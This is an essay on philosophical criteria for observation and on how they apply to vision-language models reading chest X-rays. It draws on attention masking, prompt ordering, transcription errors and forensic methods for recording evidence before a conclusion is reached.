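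Sellars used a story about a tie shop to show how much knowledge a simple report requires. John sells ties and has just had electric light installed. He calls a tie green under the lamp, then carries it outside and finds that it is blue. He learns to say "it looks green" when he is under the lamp. He can say this only because he already knows what green things are and which light to judge them in, even though the remark sounds more cautious and more basic than "it is green". So reports of how things look, which phenomenalists wanted as a foundation, depend on knowledge of ordinary objects.

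Sellars concluded that to observe that a tie is green, a person must know that her saying so is a reliable sign of green things in those conditions. This seems to make a first observation impossible, because she would need earlier observations to learn that she was reliable. He answered that a child starts by responding correctly without yet knowing anything. Later, when she has the concepts, she can remember those responses and count them as evidence of her reliability.

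Robert Brandom, who built on Sellars's work, divides observation into two abilities. The first is to respond reliably to a difference in the world, as a thermostat does, or a parrot that squawks "red" at red things. The second is to understand the response as a claim, which includes knowing what follows from it and what would count against it. A person observes when she makes such a claim as a direct response, without inferring it from another claim. A trained physicist who glances at a bubble chamber picture and says "mu-meson" (a subatomic particle) has observed a mu-meson in this sense. If a colleague challenges her, she can fall back on describing a hooked track and infer the particle from that. The same words can therefore report an observation on one occasion and an inference on another, so a list of observation words can't separate the two.

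John McDowell objected that the physicist sees only the track, and that observing a thing requires an experience in which the thing itself is present. Brandom thought a theory of observation didn't need experience in this role, since the physicist's reliability and her grasp of the claim already justify what she says. But reliability depends on circumstances, so anyone who calls an observer reliable has to say where. A driver who can recognise barns at a glance stops being reliable in a district full of barn fronts with nothing behind them, even though the driver hasn't changed.

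Churchland raises a further problem by imagining a community whose members grow up believing that heat is a fluid called caloric. When they touch a hot kettle, they say it has a high caloric pressure as immediately as other people say it is hot. They infer nothing and reliably distinguish hot kettles from cold ones, but they are wrong, because there is no caloric. Fodor responded that the theory has changed how they describe their experience, not the experience itself. Fodor may be right, but other people hear only the descriptions. A reliable response shows that an observer can detect some difference in the world, but not that she has described it correctly.

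### A clear path from the object

Dudley Shapere noticed that astrophysicists in the 1960s and 1970s spoke of "directly observing" the centre of the sun, which no one will ever see. *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge (1986)* remarks that this use of perceptual words is standard among scientists. To make sense of it, Shapere proposed in 1982 that scientists observe an object directly if a suitable receptor receives information that has travelled from the object without interference.

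His case was an experiment run by the chemist Raymond Davis. Light from the sun's centre takes many thousands of years to escape because matter keeps absorbing and re-emitting it, so sunlight carries little information about the centre. Nuclear reactions there also produce neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything and reach the earth in about eight minutes. Davis placed a tank of about 380,000 litres of dry-cleaning fluid deep in a South Dakota gold mine. Occasionally a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon, and every few weeks his team flushed out the argon and counted the atoms as they decayed.

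Calling this an observation requires theories of how the sun makes neutrinos, how they travel, and how they react with chlorine. Shapere regarded this as a strength, because scientists can observe more as they learn more physics. He also held that they may rely on background theories that have been successful and that nobody has a specific reason to doubt.

*Shapere on Observation* objects that Shapere's examples don't fit his definition. The definition treats a signal as either disturbed or undisturbed, but interference is a matter of probability, since a few neutrinos do react on the way and a very few photons might not. The paper tries to repair the definition by asking how much the information has changed in transit, but argues that even this version is not sufficient. A defender could accept that directness comes in degrees and still say that neutrinos carry better information about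 the sun's centre than sunlight does.

Later physics provided an example of the objection. Davis counted only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted, and physicists disagreed for decades about whether the theory of the sun or the experiment was wrong. Around 2001, measurements in Canada showed that many of the neutrinos change type before they reach the earth. Davis's tank could detect only one type, so his count was sound, but the theory of transmission, which was supposed to make the observation direct, was wrong. Shapere's definition allows for such revisions, but it means that scientists can be wrong for thirty years about whether they have observed something directly.

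### Data and phenomena

A definition as broad as Shapere's also stretches the word "observation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of brain scans from functional magnetic resonance imaging. The scanner picks up radio signals from the blood, algorithms estimate oxygen levels from the signals, researchers use further assumptions to infer brain activity from those levels, and a computer shows the result as a coloured picture. We can call the picture an observation, but people trusted observation because it seemed to involve less calculation than other ways of finding things out.

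Bogen and Woodward's *Saving the Phenomena* (1988) distinguishes data, the individual records that an instrument or a person produces, from phenomena, the stable features of the world that scientists use data to detect. In their account, theories explain phenomena but generally cannot explain data. For example, they argue that nobody observes that "lead melts at 327 degrees C", which the philosopher Ernest Nagel had listed among laws about observable things.

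A technician who measures the melting point may put powdered lead in a thin tube, attach a temperature sensor to the outside and note the reading when the tube changes colour. If she repeats this, the readings differ slightly each time. They depend on the purity of the lead, the working of the sensor, how quickly she notices the colour and many other small causes, and no theory of lead could predict them all. If the errors are independent of each other, about equal in size, as likely to be positive as negative, and add up, the readings will follow a roughly normal distribution, and their mean will be a good estimate of the true melting point. The standard error says how precise the estimate is:

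standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the readings and n is how many there are. For instance, if 25 readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the standard error is 0.5 / 5, or 0.1. The technician could then report 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees, even if none of her readings was exactly 327.5.

The calculation deals only with errors that vary from one reading to the next. There is always a small gap between the lead and the sensor, and if it made every reading half a degree too low, the mean would be half a degree too low, however many readings she took. To find such an error, she has to know how the apparatus works. Bogen and Woodward are therefore concerned with whether her data can support an inference to the phenomenon, and think it makes little difference whether she "really sees" the melting point or only a mark on a scale.

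Critics have questioned how sharply Bogen and Woodward can separate data from phenomena. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sabina Leonelli rejects their view that data remain tied to one experimental setting, because researchers can reuse carefully prepared data in new settings. Scientists also sometimes have to explain individual data. In precision electronics, for example, some noise occurs because light arrives in separate particles, and some comes from heat. Cooling the detector reduces only the heat noise, so an engineer has to work out which kind she has. A phenomenon in one study can also serve as evidence in the next, as lead's melting point does for a theory of how its atoms bond. Bogen and Woodward accept this last point. Their view requires only that data and phenomena have distinct roles within each study, even if the same number plays different roles in different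 studies.

### Independence from the question

Both sides of a dispute about measles can trust a thermometer, and Peter Kosso and others drew a criterion from cases like this. Kosso's *Observability and Observation in Physical Science* (1986) resists dividing things into observable and unobservable, and focuses instead on what information people can receive by interacting with them. He later listed several ways one observation can be better than another, including how much interpretation it needs and whether the theories used to interpret it are independent of the theory about the object.

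When a scientist uses assumptions to get from a reading to a result, the result can independently test a hypothesis if the assumptions don't include that hypothesis and her reasons for accepting them don't depend on it. The same conditions apply to rival hypotheses, because presupposing either the hypothesis or a rival would bias the test. For example, a radiologist has independent evidence of pneumonia if she reports a faint patch as an opacity because of what she sees on the film, but not if she reports it because she already suspects pneumonia.

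According to Fodor, this is close to how working scientists talk. They speak of "observed" reaction times because they assume in the experiment that the clock works. Once they suspect that the clock is broken, they may no longer call the times they read off it "observed". Fodor thought this usage reasonable but wanted a distinction between observation and inference that didn't depend on the question being asked. For testing a particular claim, however, it is more useful to let the distinction change with the question.

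Reaching the same result by independent methods is even more valuable. Ian Hacking described small dense bodies in blood platelets that appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments rely on different physics, so an error in the theory behind one is unlikely to produce the same dots in the same places under the other.

Independence is not always necessary, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Ronald Laymon about Michelson and Morley's experiments to detect the earth's motion through the ether. Their instrument sent light along two arms at right angles, and they expected the interference fringes to shift as they turned it. To calculate the size of the shift, they assumed that the arms keep their length. When no shift appeared, Lorentz and FitzGerald suggested that motion through the ether shortens the arms. Morley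 and Dayton Miller then tested that suggestion, but still assumed no shortening when they measured the arms. Laymon points out that this was harmless, because assuming the opposite would have changed the calculation negligibly.

An assumption that belongs to the theory under test is a problem only if it changes the result. Researchers can often check this by changing the assumption and repeating the calculation. The encyclopedia summarises 2025 work by Doboszewski and Elder, who collect five strategies for cases such as black holes, where physicists must use the theory they want to test. Researchers can look for independent evidence, or relax an assumption and widen the error bars to cover the resulting changes. They can compare the data with a specific rival theory, or look for effects that many rivals would produce. They can also add an adjustable quantity to the model that represents a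 possible departure from the theory, and see which value best fits the data.

An independent result can still be false, since a broken thermometer is as independent of measles as a working one. Applying the criterion also requires knowing which assumptions went into a result, and these are often hard to discover from the result alone.

### Results that keep their records

The philosopher Nora Mills Boyd makes that knowledge part of the evidence. In *Evidence Enriched*, she stops giving human observation special status and offers an account of evidence that fits modern instruments. Bakshi's (2022) critical seminar handout, *Boyd's "Evidence Enriched"*, reproduces her main definitions. A line of evidence is the sequence of results from the first records of data collection, through every stage of processing, to the final figure. Auxiliary information is the record of where the data came from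 and what researchers did to them. Evidence consists of both.

Boyd calls a result "well adapted" to testing a theory if everything researchers presupposed in producing it is compatible with the theory, or if the presuppositions make no relevant difference to the test. The second condition covers Laymon's case. When a result is badly adapted, scientists can go back along the line of evidence to an earlier stage that doesn't presuppose anything objectionable, and reprocess the data with different assumptions. Norton's "winding back" is the same procedure, and Boyd specifies what records it requires.

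Boyd's example is the rate at which the universe expands. Edwin Hubble estimated it at about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years), while data from the Planck satellite gave 67.8 ± 0.9. The two numbers contradict each other when taken alone, but Boyd holds that they need not if each is read as the value that follows from its own presuppositions.

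Bakshi objects that this makes evidence too weak to use. A theory might predict a single value for the expansion rate. If the evidence is only that Hubble's assumptions lead to one figure and the satellite team's lead to another, it is unclear what either has to do with the theory. He also doubts anyone ever thought scientists could combine results without knowing how others produced them.

The first objection fails because scientists can check the presuppositions. Hubble's distances relied on stars whose brightness varies regularly, and in 1952 Walter Baade announced that astronomers had confused two kinds of these stars. Correcting the mistake roughly doubled the estimated distances and halved the estimated expansion rate. Astronomers could make the correction because they knew which stars Hubble had used and how he had calculated from them. If he had left only the figure of 500, they could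 have rejected it but not corrected it. Bakshi's second objection is fairer, because Boyd's proposal is more a requirement for people who report evidence than a discovery about evidence, and many reports don't meet it.

The record has to cover more steps than people usually remember. Alisa Bokulich identifies seven ways models enter data, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. Some models convert one quantity into another, as in a thermometer reading. Others subtract background noise, fill in missing values, change the scale of the data, or merge different sources, such as tree rings and ships' logbooks. Some blend measurements with simulation output, and some data are entirely simulated. A reader who sees only the finished dataset may be unable to tell which values were measured and which came from a model.

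The table compares the criteria.

| Criterion | What counts as observed | Absolute or relative | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | How things look, in the terms available to the perceptual process | Set by the observer's perceptual system, though long training may alter it | Change the observer's beliefs but not the stimulus, and use a measure that separates appearance from judgment |
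| Agreement among speakers | Whatever a sentence reports, if competent speakers who witness the occasion give the same verdict | Relative to a community | Ask speakers with different background knowledge, separately |
| Reliable response without inference | Whatever a trained observer reports reliably and directly, and understands as a claim | Relative to the observer's training, the surroundings and the occasion | Test the observer on known cases in similar surroundings, and ask what she would fall back on if challenged |
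| Direct transmission | An object whose information reaches a suitable receptor without interference | Relative to the physics of the time | Trace what could alter the signal on its way, and calibrate the receptor |
| Data and phenomena | Individual records, from which researchers infer the phenomenon | Relative to the study, since one study's phenomenon can be another's evidence | Repeat the measurement, look for systematic error and recalculate the estimate |
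| Independence | A result that doesn't rely on the hypothesis under test or on its rivals | Relative to the question | List the assumptions behind the result, change any that belong to the hypothesis and see whether the result changes |
| Enriched evidence | Any result, raw or processed, that comes with a record of how people produced it | Relative to the theory that the reader wants to test | Follow the record back to an acceptable stage and redo the later steps |

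## Where the line could fall inside a trained model

To apply any of these criteria, an overseer first has to choose a stage of the model's work. The hospital's chest X-ray, for example, takes several forms between the file on disk and the sentence "there is an opacity in the right lower lobe", and someone could reasonably call any of them the observation.

### From the file to the encoder

The stored file is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Training contributed nothing to it, since the hospital would have stored the same numbers without the model. It counts as data in Bogen and Woodward's sense, and it does well on Shapere's criterion because physicists understand how X-rays pass through a chest and reach a detector. The machine's software may already have adjusted the contrast, but the assumptions behind that adjustment concern X-rays and detectors, not pneumonia.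 But a grid of numbers isn't a claim, so radiologists can't agree or disagree with it, and nothing follows from it until somebody interprets it.

The model may not receive the whole file either. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) describes how images enter MedGemma, Google's open medical model. Software resizes each image to 896 × 896 pixels and rescales the brightness values to between 0 and 1. An encoder then turns the result into 256 image tokens, so each token stands for 896² / 256 = 3,136 pixels. If the original was three times as wide and three times as high, each token stands for about 28,000 of the original pixels. A radiologist who checks the report against the full-size image may see a hairline edge that the model could not have detected.

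What an image encoder has learned can matter more than how much detail it receives. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) compares an encoder that takes 448 × 448 pixel images with an older chest X-ray model that takes 1280 × 1280 pixel images, and the lower-resolution encoder scored 2.0% higher on average.

*Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps in a common design. Software cuts a large image into tiles, typically 448 pixels square, and the encoder divides each tile into patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, a tile contains 448² / 14² = 1,024 of them, and merging each two-by-two block leaves 256 tokens. The encoder processes each tile separately, so if an opacity crosses the edge of a tile, the model can't combine the two parts until the language model receives them. The patches are still squares of pixels and contain no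 more theory than the file did. Training first affects the processing when the encoder multiplies those pixels by its weights.

Developers usually start by training the encoder on billions of captioned images. A second network processes the captions, and training adjusts both networks until an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. The developers then discard the caption network. This training teaches the encoder to separate images that people describe differently, but does less to preserve differences that nobody writes down. If the captions on medical images often name diseases, the encoder may also have learned to emphasize patterns associated with those names.

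The encoder's output nevertheless meets Fodor's criterion of encapsulation, because a standard encoder never receives the question. Its output is the same whether the user asks about pneumonia or a broken rib. Churchland's objection also applies, since training has built the same assumptions into every use of the encoder. The output fails Quine's and Brandom's criteria, because a list of numbers is not a sentence that anyone could accept or reject. When the question is whether the patient has pneumonia, the output may also fail Kosso's test of independence if diagnoses in the captions helped shape that output.

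### Why a later question cannot change the image's internal states

The language model keeps a list of numbers, called the internal state, for every position in its context. Each layer updates these states through attention, which mixes in numbers from other positions. According to *RI-Prune* (2026), the context in current models usually starts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), followed by the images and then the user's question.

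Most language models use causal attention, in which a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Understanding*, write this rule as a mask M that the model adds to its attention scores. In simplified form, the weight that position i gives to position j is:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j) + M(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k) + M(i, k))

M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

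Since exp(−∞) is 0, a later position gets no weight at all. The consequence for images follows in four steps.

1. Before the first layer, the state at position i depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence.
2. Suppose that after some layer, the state at every position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The next layer computes the new state at position i from the states at positions 1 to i. None of these depends on a token after i, so the new state doesn't either.
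3. Step 1 makes the supposition true before the first layer, and step 2 carries it from each layer to the next. It is therefore true after the last layer.
4. Suppose the image occupies positions 51 to 306 and the question starts at position 307. The image's states then depend only on the first 306 positions. If the user asks a different question, they stay the same.

Software can even compute the image's states and save them before anyone has written the question.

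In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-VL, the model from which Liu and colleagues built UniRG-CXR. They compared the states of an image shown alone with its states in a full prompt, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image, and the researchers attribute the difference to the system prompt, which came before the image. When the question also came before the image, the average was 0.86, and some patches were as low as 0.62. They then put the question on both sides of the image. The image states had a similarity of 1.000 to those from the prompt with the question only in front, so adding the question after the image did not change them.

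This means the image is only partly encapsulated. The user's question can't alter the image's states, but anything earlier in the context can. If the hospital's software places "suspected pneumonia" before the image, the model can use that suspicion as it processes every patch. The same is true of an old report placed before a new X-ray.

Fodor also required an encapsulated process to draw on a restricted stock of assumptions, and here the stock is very large. The model's parametric knowledge, including anything it has learned about pneumonia, can affect the image states in every layer. Abhinandan and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which converts an internal state into the word the model would most favour if it had to write one at that point. When they applied it to a still photograph placed before the question, some patches gave "boy" and "running". A photograph can show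 a boy with one foot off the ground, but "running" is an interpretation. The logit lens is only approximate, and a word decoded from a state isn't something the model has asserted, but the image states still aren't a neutral copy of the picture.

### Why the report is not protected

The model writes its report after it has received both the image and the question. *RI-Prune* gives the probability of a whole answer as a product with one factor for each token. For the X-ray report, it is:

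P(report) = Πₜ P(tokenₜ | system prompt, image, question, tokens before t)

The probability of every token, including the first token of the first finding, depends on the user's question. If one user asks "Is there pneumonia?" and another asks for a general description of the same image, the model starts from identical image states but may write "opacity" for only one of them.

In another experiment, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the position where Qwen3-VL produces its answer from attending to particular parts of the prompt. They used 250 pairs of yes-or-no questions. When the question came last, blocking direct access to it lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while blocking direct access to the image made no difference. Other positions could still read the image, so information about it probably reached the answer through the positions after it, including those of the question.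 If so, the answer drew on image information that had already been combined with the question, even though the image states themselves did not reflect the question. The experiment tested only one model giving short answers, and a long radiology report might draw on the image more directly.

### Exceptions

Some users put the question before the image. In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, Gupta and Gandelsman (2026) gave three models the same images and questions in both orders. Accuracy was 6 to 26 percentage points lower when the question came first. On one benchmark, InternVL2-8B's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 35.5%.

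Abhinandan and colleagues found that putting the question before the image shifted the image states towards relevant concepts. For example, when they asked whether an adult was chasing a child, "running" became "chase". Accuracy fell because the answer position attended only weakly to a question hundreds of tokens back, not because knowing the question spoiled the model's view of the image. When they repeated both the image and the question, Qwen3-VL did better than with either single order. Only the first copy of the image in such a prompt is independent of the question.

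Some designers give the encoder access to the question. Thirukovalluru and colleagues let image patches attend to the question's words in every encoder layer, which raised average scores on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points in a small model and 1.3 in a larger one. *iGVLM* (2026) feeds a summary of the user's instruction into every encoder layer. *Query-adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (2026) uses the question to set how many tokens represent the image. A question about the ribs could then determine how much information about the lung the model retains.

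Only some forms of two-way attention let the question affect how the model processes the image. In Gemma 3, the general-purpose model behind MedGemma, image positions can attend to later positions within the same image. A patch at the top can draw on one at the bottom, which breaks the rule that a state depends only on earlier positions. But image positions still can't draw on a question that comes after the image. Wang and colleagues change the mask so that they can, which removes the encapsulation entirely. This improved results on 12 benchmarks by an average of 6.2%.

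Wang and colleagues criticize ordinary image states for being static whatever the question. Thirukovalluru and colleagues also treat an encoder that ignores the question as a limitation to overcome. Designers who want higher scores therefore have a reason to make image states depend on the question, which would make them less useful as evidence. An overseer who relies on their independence has to check each model's design and the order of its prompt, and check again after an update.

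### The first sentence and the reasoning text

"There is an opacity in the right lower lobe" is the first stage that anyone can call true or false. Radiologists can examine the image independently and say whether they agree, as Quine's criterion requires, and a hospital can measure how reliably the model reports opacities in known cases. However, the sentence is not encapsulated, and training has shaped both its wording and its content.

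Some of what a model learns in training has nothing to do with the image it is given. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) describes a Google model trained on 377,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with the patient's previous one, but PaliGemma 2 receives only the current image, so its developers used another model to remove mentions of earlier X-rays from the reports. Otherwise, PaliGemma 2 could have learned to write "unchanged since the previous examination" about patients whose previous examination it had never received. That statement would look like an observation and would often be true.

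If the model writes out its reasoning before the report, it usually mixes claims about the image with inferences that go beyond it. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Perceval, a checker that picks out the claims about the image, compares each with the image and lists the ones it classifies as false. It can also cut the text off just before a false claim and have the model continue from there. This helps because a later remark about the X-ray may otherwise come from an early mistake in the reasoning rather than from the image.

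Perceval shows that software can separate observation reports from the rest of the reasoning by their content, wherever they appear. But Perceval is itself a vision-language model built on Qwen2.5-VL, and its developers trained it on another model's judgments of which claims were false. It could share blind spots with the models it checks, especially those from the same family.

For most purposes, an overseer should treat the file as the input record and the first descriptive sentence as the model's report of what it observed there. The question influences the model's internal states less than it influences that sentence, but people need a tool such as the logit lens to read those states, and its output also needs interpreting.

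### When the input is not what people assume

The file can serve as the record only if it is what the model received, or if someone knows how the two differ. A language model receives text as numbers, each identifying a piece of text called a token, though people tend to assume it gets the letters on the screen. In 2024, language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", often answering two. GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". The numbers for these tokens don't show which letters they contain, so to count the r's, the model must have learned during training that "str" contains one and "berry" two.

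A model's claim that a word contains three r's depends on remembered spelling, though it looks like a plain reading of the text. Newer models usually get such questions right, but a correct answer can still come from memory. If the model writes the word out letter by letter, it can count the letters it has written, but it had to recall the spelling to write them. If an agent instead runs a short program that counts characters in the stored text, the result comes from the letters themselves. Only this third method is a measurement, though all three could give the same answer.

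Speech recognition can make the opposite error, supplying words where the input has none. OpenAI's Whisper encodes a recording and then writes the transcript one token at a time, much as a language model would, so it can produce a likely continuation even during a pause. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence. Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia, who tended to pause for longer.

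Suppose a clinic gives such a transcript to a second model, which summarises the visit. The summary may quote the patient's words exactly as they appear in the transcript, and an overseer who compares the two will find no error. But the transcript is already another model's report, and the record of what the patient said is the audio. If the clinic has deleted the audio, nobody can check the transcript against it.

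### Whether learning from data is free of theory

These examples make it hard to believe that a trained model adds nothing to what is in the data. Some scientists and philosophers have nevertheless described machine learning as theory-free, because it finds patterns without anyone specifying how the subject works. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that no scientific use of machine learning is free of theory, which she defines as any prior knowledge or conceptualisation of the subject.

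Andrews's main argument is that machine learning is a form of induction, since it extends patterns from known cases to new ones, and induction always needs assumptions. Someone needs a concept of a disease even to treat several X-rays as cases of it. Andrews also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which state, roughly, that no learning method would outperform any other at predicting new cases if every possible pattern in the world were equally likely. So a method that succeeds must suit the patterns that actually exist.

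Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, reply that building a model can be "theory-indifferent", meaning that it does not require the theory of the subject. They compare it with a standard epidemic model that divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Its designers had to know some immunology to write the equations. An engineer training an image network can use the same kind of network and the same procedure for adjusting the weights whether the images show cats and dogs or moles and melanomas. Theory can help, as it did with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but they hold that engineers can build accurate models without it.

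The no-free-lunch theorems don't refute this, because the assumption they require about the data could be a general one, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to belong together, rather than a theory of lungs. Andrews's argument from data is stronger. Before training begins, somebody has decided which patients to X-ray and how to label what the images show. Termine and colleagues accept that theory enters through these decisions. They use the term "theory-infection" for theory that enters a model through its data but plays no part in how engineers built it. They don't count preparing the data as part of building the model, because different people usually do it and many models can share one dataset.

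That boundary makes sense for deciding what an engineer needs to study. It matters much less to someone reading an X-ray report, who wants to know what shaped the word "opacity", regardless of who was responsible. An engineer who has never heard of pneumonia could train a model on radiologists' reports, and the model would still learn their categories and habits. The two sides agree on this more than their slogans suggest.

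They also agree that using a model in science requires theory. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, discuss a program that classified mutations as cancer-causing or neutral. Its developers compared the results with known processes, such as cell growth, to judge whether what the program had learned made biological sense. Similarly, two hospitals could run the same X-ray model on the same image and draw different conclusions because their physicians interpret "opacity" differently, and retraining the model wouldn't remove that difference.

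The earlier version also describes how models that detect psychiatric disorders from brain scans have changed. Researchers used to choose the features themselves, such as the thickness of the cortex, because theory linked them to the disorder. Newer networks learn their own features from the pixels, and experts may not be able to interpret them. Termine and colleagues regard this as a move towards theory-indifference. It also makes Kosso's criterion harder to apply, because a critic can ask whether cortical thickness presupposes the diagnosis under test, but cannot easily ask the same about a feature that experts can't interpret.

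## Getting the evidence down before the conclusion

An overseer cannot remove training's influence on how a model uses the word "opacity", but she can keep a particular hypothesis from influencing it. The simplest method is to collect the observation report before its writer learns the hypothesis. Forensic scientists have argued about this method for about two decades, largely because of one fingerprint case.

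### Recording the trace before seeing the suspect

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had no part in them. Other experts confirmed the match, and the FBI arrested him. The first examiner had marked seven points on the print from the scene before comparing it with Mayfield's. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, recount that the examiner then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print better. They quote a finding that FBI examiners also began to see features that weren't there, "suggested to the examiners by features in the Mayfield prints".

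In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the case to test five experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed months earlier to an unannounced test. A colleague handed each of them a pair of prints, said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked for a judgment based on the prints alone. Each expert had actually declared that pair a match in a real case about five years before. This time, one again called it a match, three called it a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

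Experts might also change their minds over five years without any prompting. Dror and Charlton allowed for this in a follow-up with six experts and 48 judgments, half of which came with no suggestion. The experts changed 4 of 24 earlier decisions when the instructions contained a suggestion, such as that the suspect had confessed, and 2 of 24 when they didn't. A difference of two decisions is weak evidence that context matters, but the changes made without a suggestion show that experts don't always repeat their own decisions. Five of the six changes involved difficult pairs, which fits Brewer and Lambert's view that expectation most affects how people judge unclear stimuli.

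Other results are mixed. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. But *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) found that context made fingerprint experts more reluctant to declare a match and influenced untrained people more than experts.

These experiments measured conclusions, but anyone who relies on separated reports also needs to know whether seeing the suspect's print changes what an examiner records about the print from the scene. In *Cognitive Issues in Fingerprint Analysis*, Dror, Champod and colleagues (2011) gave 20 experts ten scene prints and asked them to count the minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork. Each expert saw five of the prints alone and five beside the matching print. They counted an average of 12.7 minutiae in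 the prints they saw alone and 10.1 in those they saw beside a match, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had enough for a comparison. (Ulery and colleagues describe this result as an increase, but the average fell.) The experts' counts also varied widely when they saw no suspect's print. For one scene print, the ten experts who saw it alone counted between 9 and 30 minutiae.

In sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the scene print and records its features before seeing any suspect's print, then separately records any later changes. *Biased and Biasing* explains that this order is meant to let the evidence, rather than the suspect, drive the examiner's thinking. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that covers all the information an expert receives. The expert starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, so a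 handwriting expert reads the disputed document before looking at the suspect's handwriting.

Recording the evidence first doesn't stop people from revising it. In Ulery and colleagues' experiment, software made 170 examiners mark the minutiae in each scene print before it showed them the suspect's print. The examiners then added or deleted minutiae in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match. Many of these changes were probably legitimate, because a clear print can draw attention to a real feature in a smudged one. But in the one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the corresponding minutiae after seeing the suspect's print. Without the earlier record, nobody could have told those points from ones the examiner had found independently. Still, revisions are so common that a revision alone is a poor sign of error.

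Some forensic scientists object that context makes decisions more accurate, so hiding it throws information away. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's reply, a probability model in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker matches, which markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. A simpler reply is that a confession may well be good evidence of guilt, but if it influences the fingerprint report, a jury that hears about both will count the confession twice.

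### Describing first

The equivalent for a model is to use two sessions. In the first, the hospital's software gives the model the X-ray and a neutral instruction to describe it, leaving out the suspected diagnosis, the old report and the physician's question. The software stores the description, then gives it to a second session with the question. The sessions must be separate because text placed before an image can alter how the network processes it, and the question influences every word of the answer. If the software carries nothing else over between sessions, isolation is easier to achieve than in a crime laboratory, where an examiner may hear about the confession in conversation. The hospital can also rerun the first session with the diagnosis included and compare the two descriptions, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first attempt.

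A leading question can shift a model's internal states, as Abhinandan and colleagues' example of "running" and "chase" showed. A change in the model's description is harder to interpret, because irrelevant material can also change its answers. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested the reverse case, whether images influence judgments about text. Researchers gave 13 vision-language models 200 sentences, each containing a phrase with a literal and a figurative reading, and told them to choose the reading from the sentence alone. Adding an image that matched the correct reading changed 20.5% of the answers, and a misleading image changed 19.4%. Only 37% of the answers that differed between the two images moved towards the reading shown, so the images mostly made the answers less stable without moving them towards that reading.

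A hospital that wants to know whether "suspected pneumonia" leads its model therefore needs a comparison with irrelevant text. Two studies show how to write misleading and irrelevant text. For *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), a language model wrote persuasive messages for a wrong answer, some of which presented invented visual details as fact. For *When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026), a model wrote short remarks about an image that were true but irrelevant to the question. The text is leading the hospital's model if false messages move its descriptions towards the false answer and irrelevant remarks don't.

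Asking for a description first can also distort what the model does next. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) used a scene in which a "director" can see only some of the blocks and asks for "the largest block", so the sensible choice is the largest block the director can see. When researchers first asked which blocks the director could see, six GPT models became 12 to 88 percentage points more likely to pick a block hidden from the director, although their reports of what the director saw were mostly correct. Once the prompt added that the director does not know about or refer to hidden blocks, fewer than 1% of replies combined a correct report with the wrong choice. The first question had apparently changed how the models interpreted the request. An overseer can detect this by making the same request with and without the preceding question.

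Neutral descriptions can also omit relevant evidence, because a model that hasn't been given the question may leave out the faint edge that would answer it. If the second session receives only the description, its conclusion can't use that edge. If it also receives the image, it may find the edge, or it may report one that isn't there because someone mentioned pneumonia. Forensic practice suggests allowing the second look but recording any new findings separately, so that a physician can see which ones the model reported only after receiving the question. None of this removes the expectations the model acquired in training, which are the same in both sessions.

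### Quotations that software can check

When the source is a text, an overseer can go beyond asking for an early description and require the model to copy the words it relies on. Software can then search the source for those words, so checking that they appear there takes no expertise. Google DeepMind's GopherCite popularised this approach in 2022. Menick and colleagues trained the model to support its answers with verbatim quotes, using people's judgments of which supported answers were better.

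Strong models now copy text accurately if the instructions are clear. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked them 222 questions, and required an exact quotation for every clinical claim. The check on these quotations allowed small formatting differences. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed, compared with 69.0% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66.2% of those from GPT-4.1 mini.

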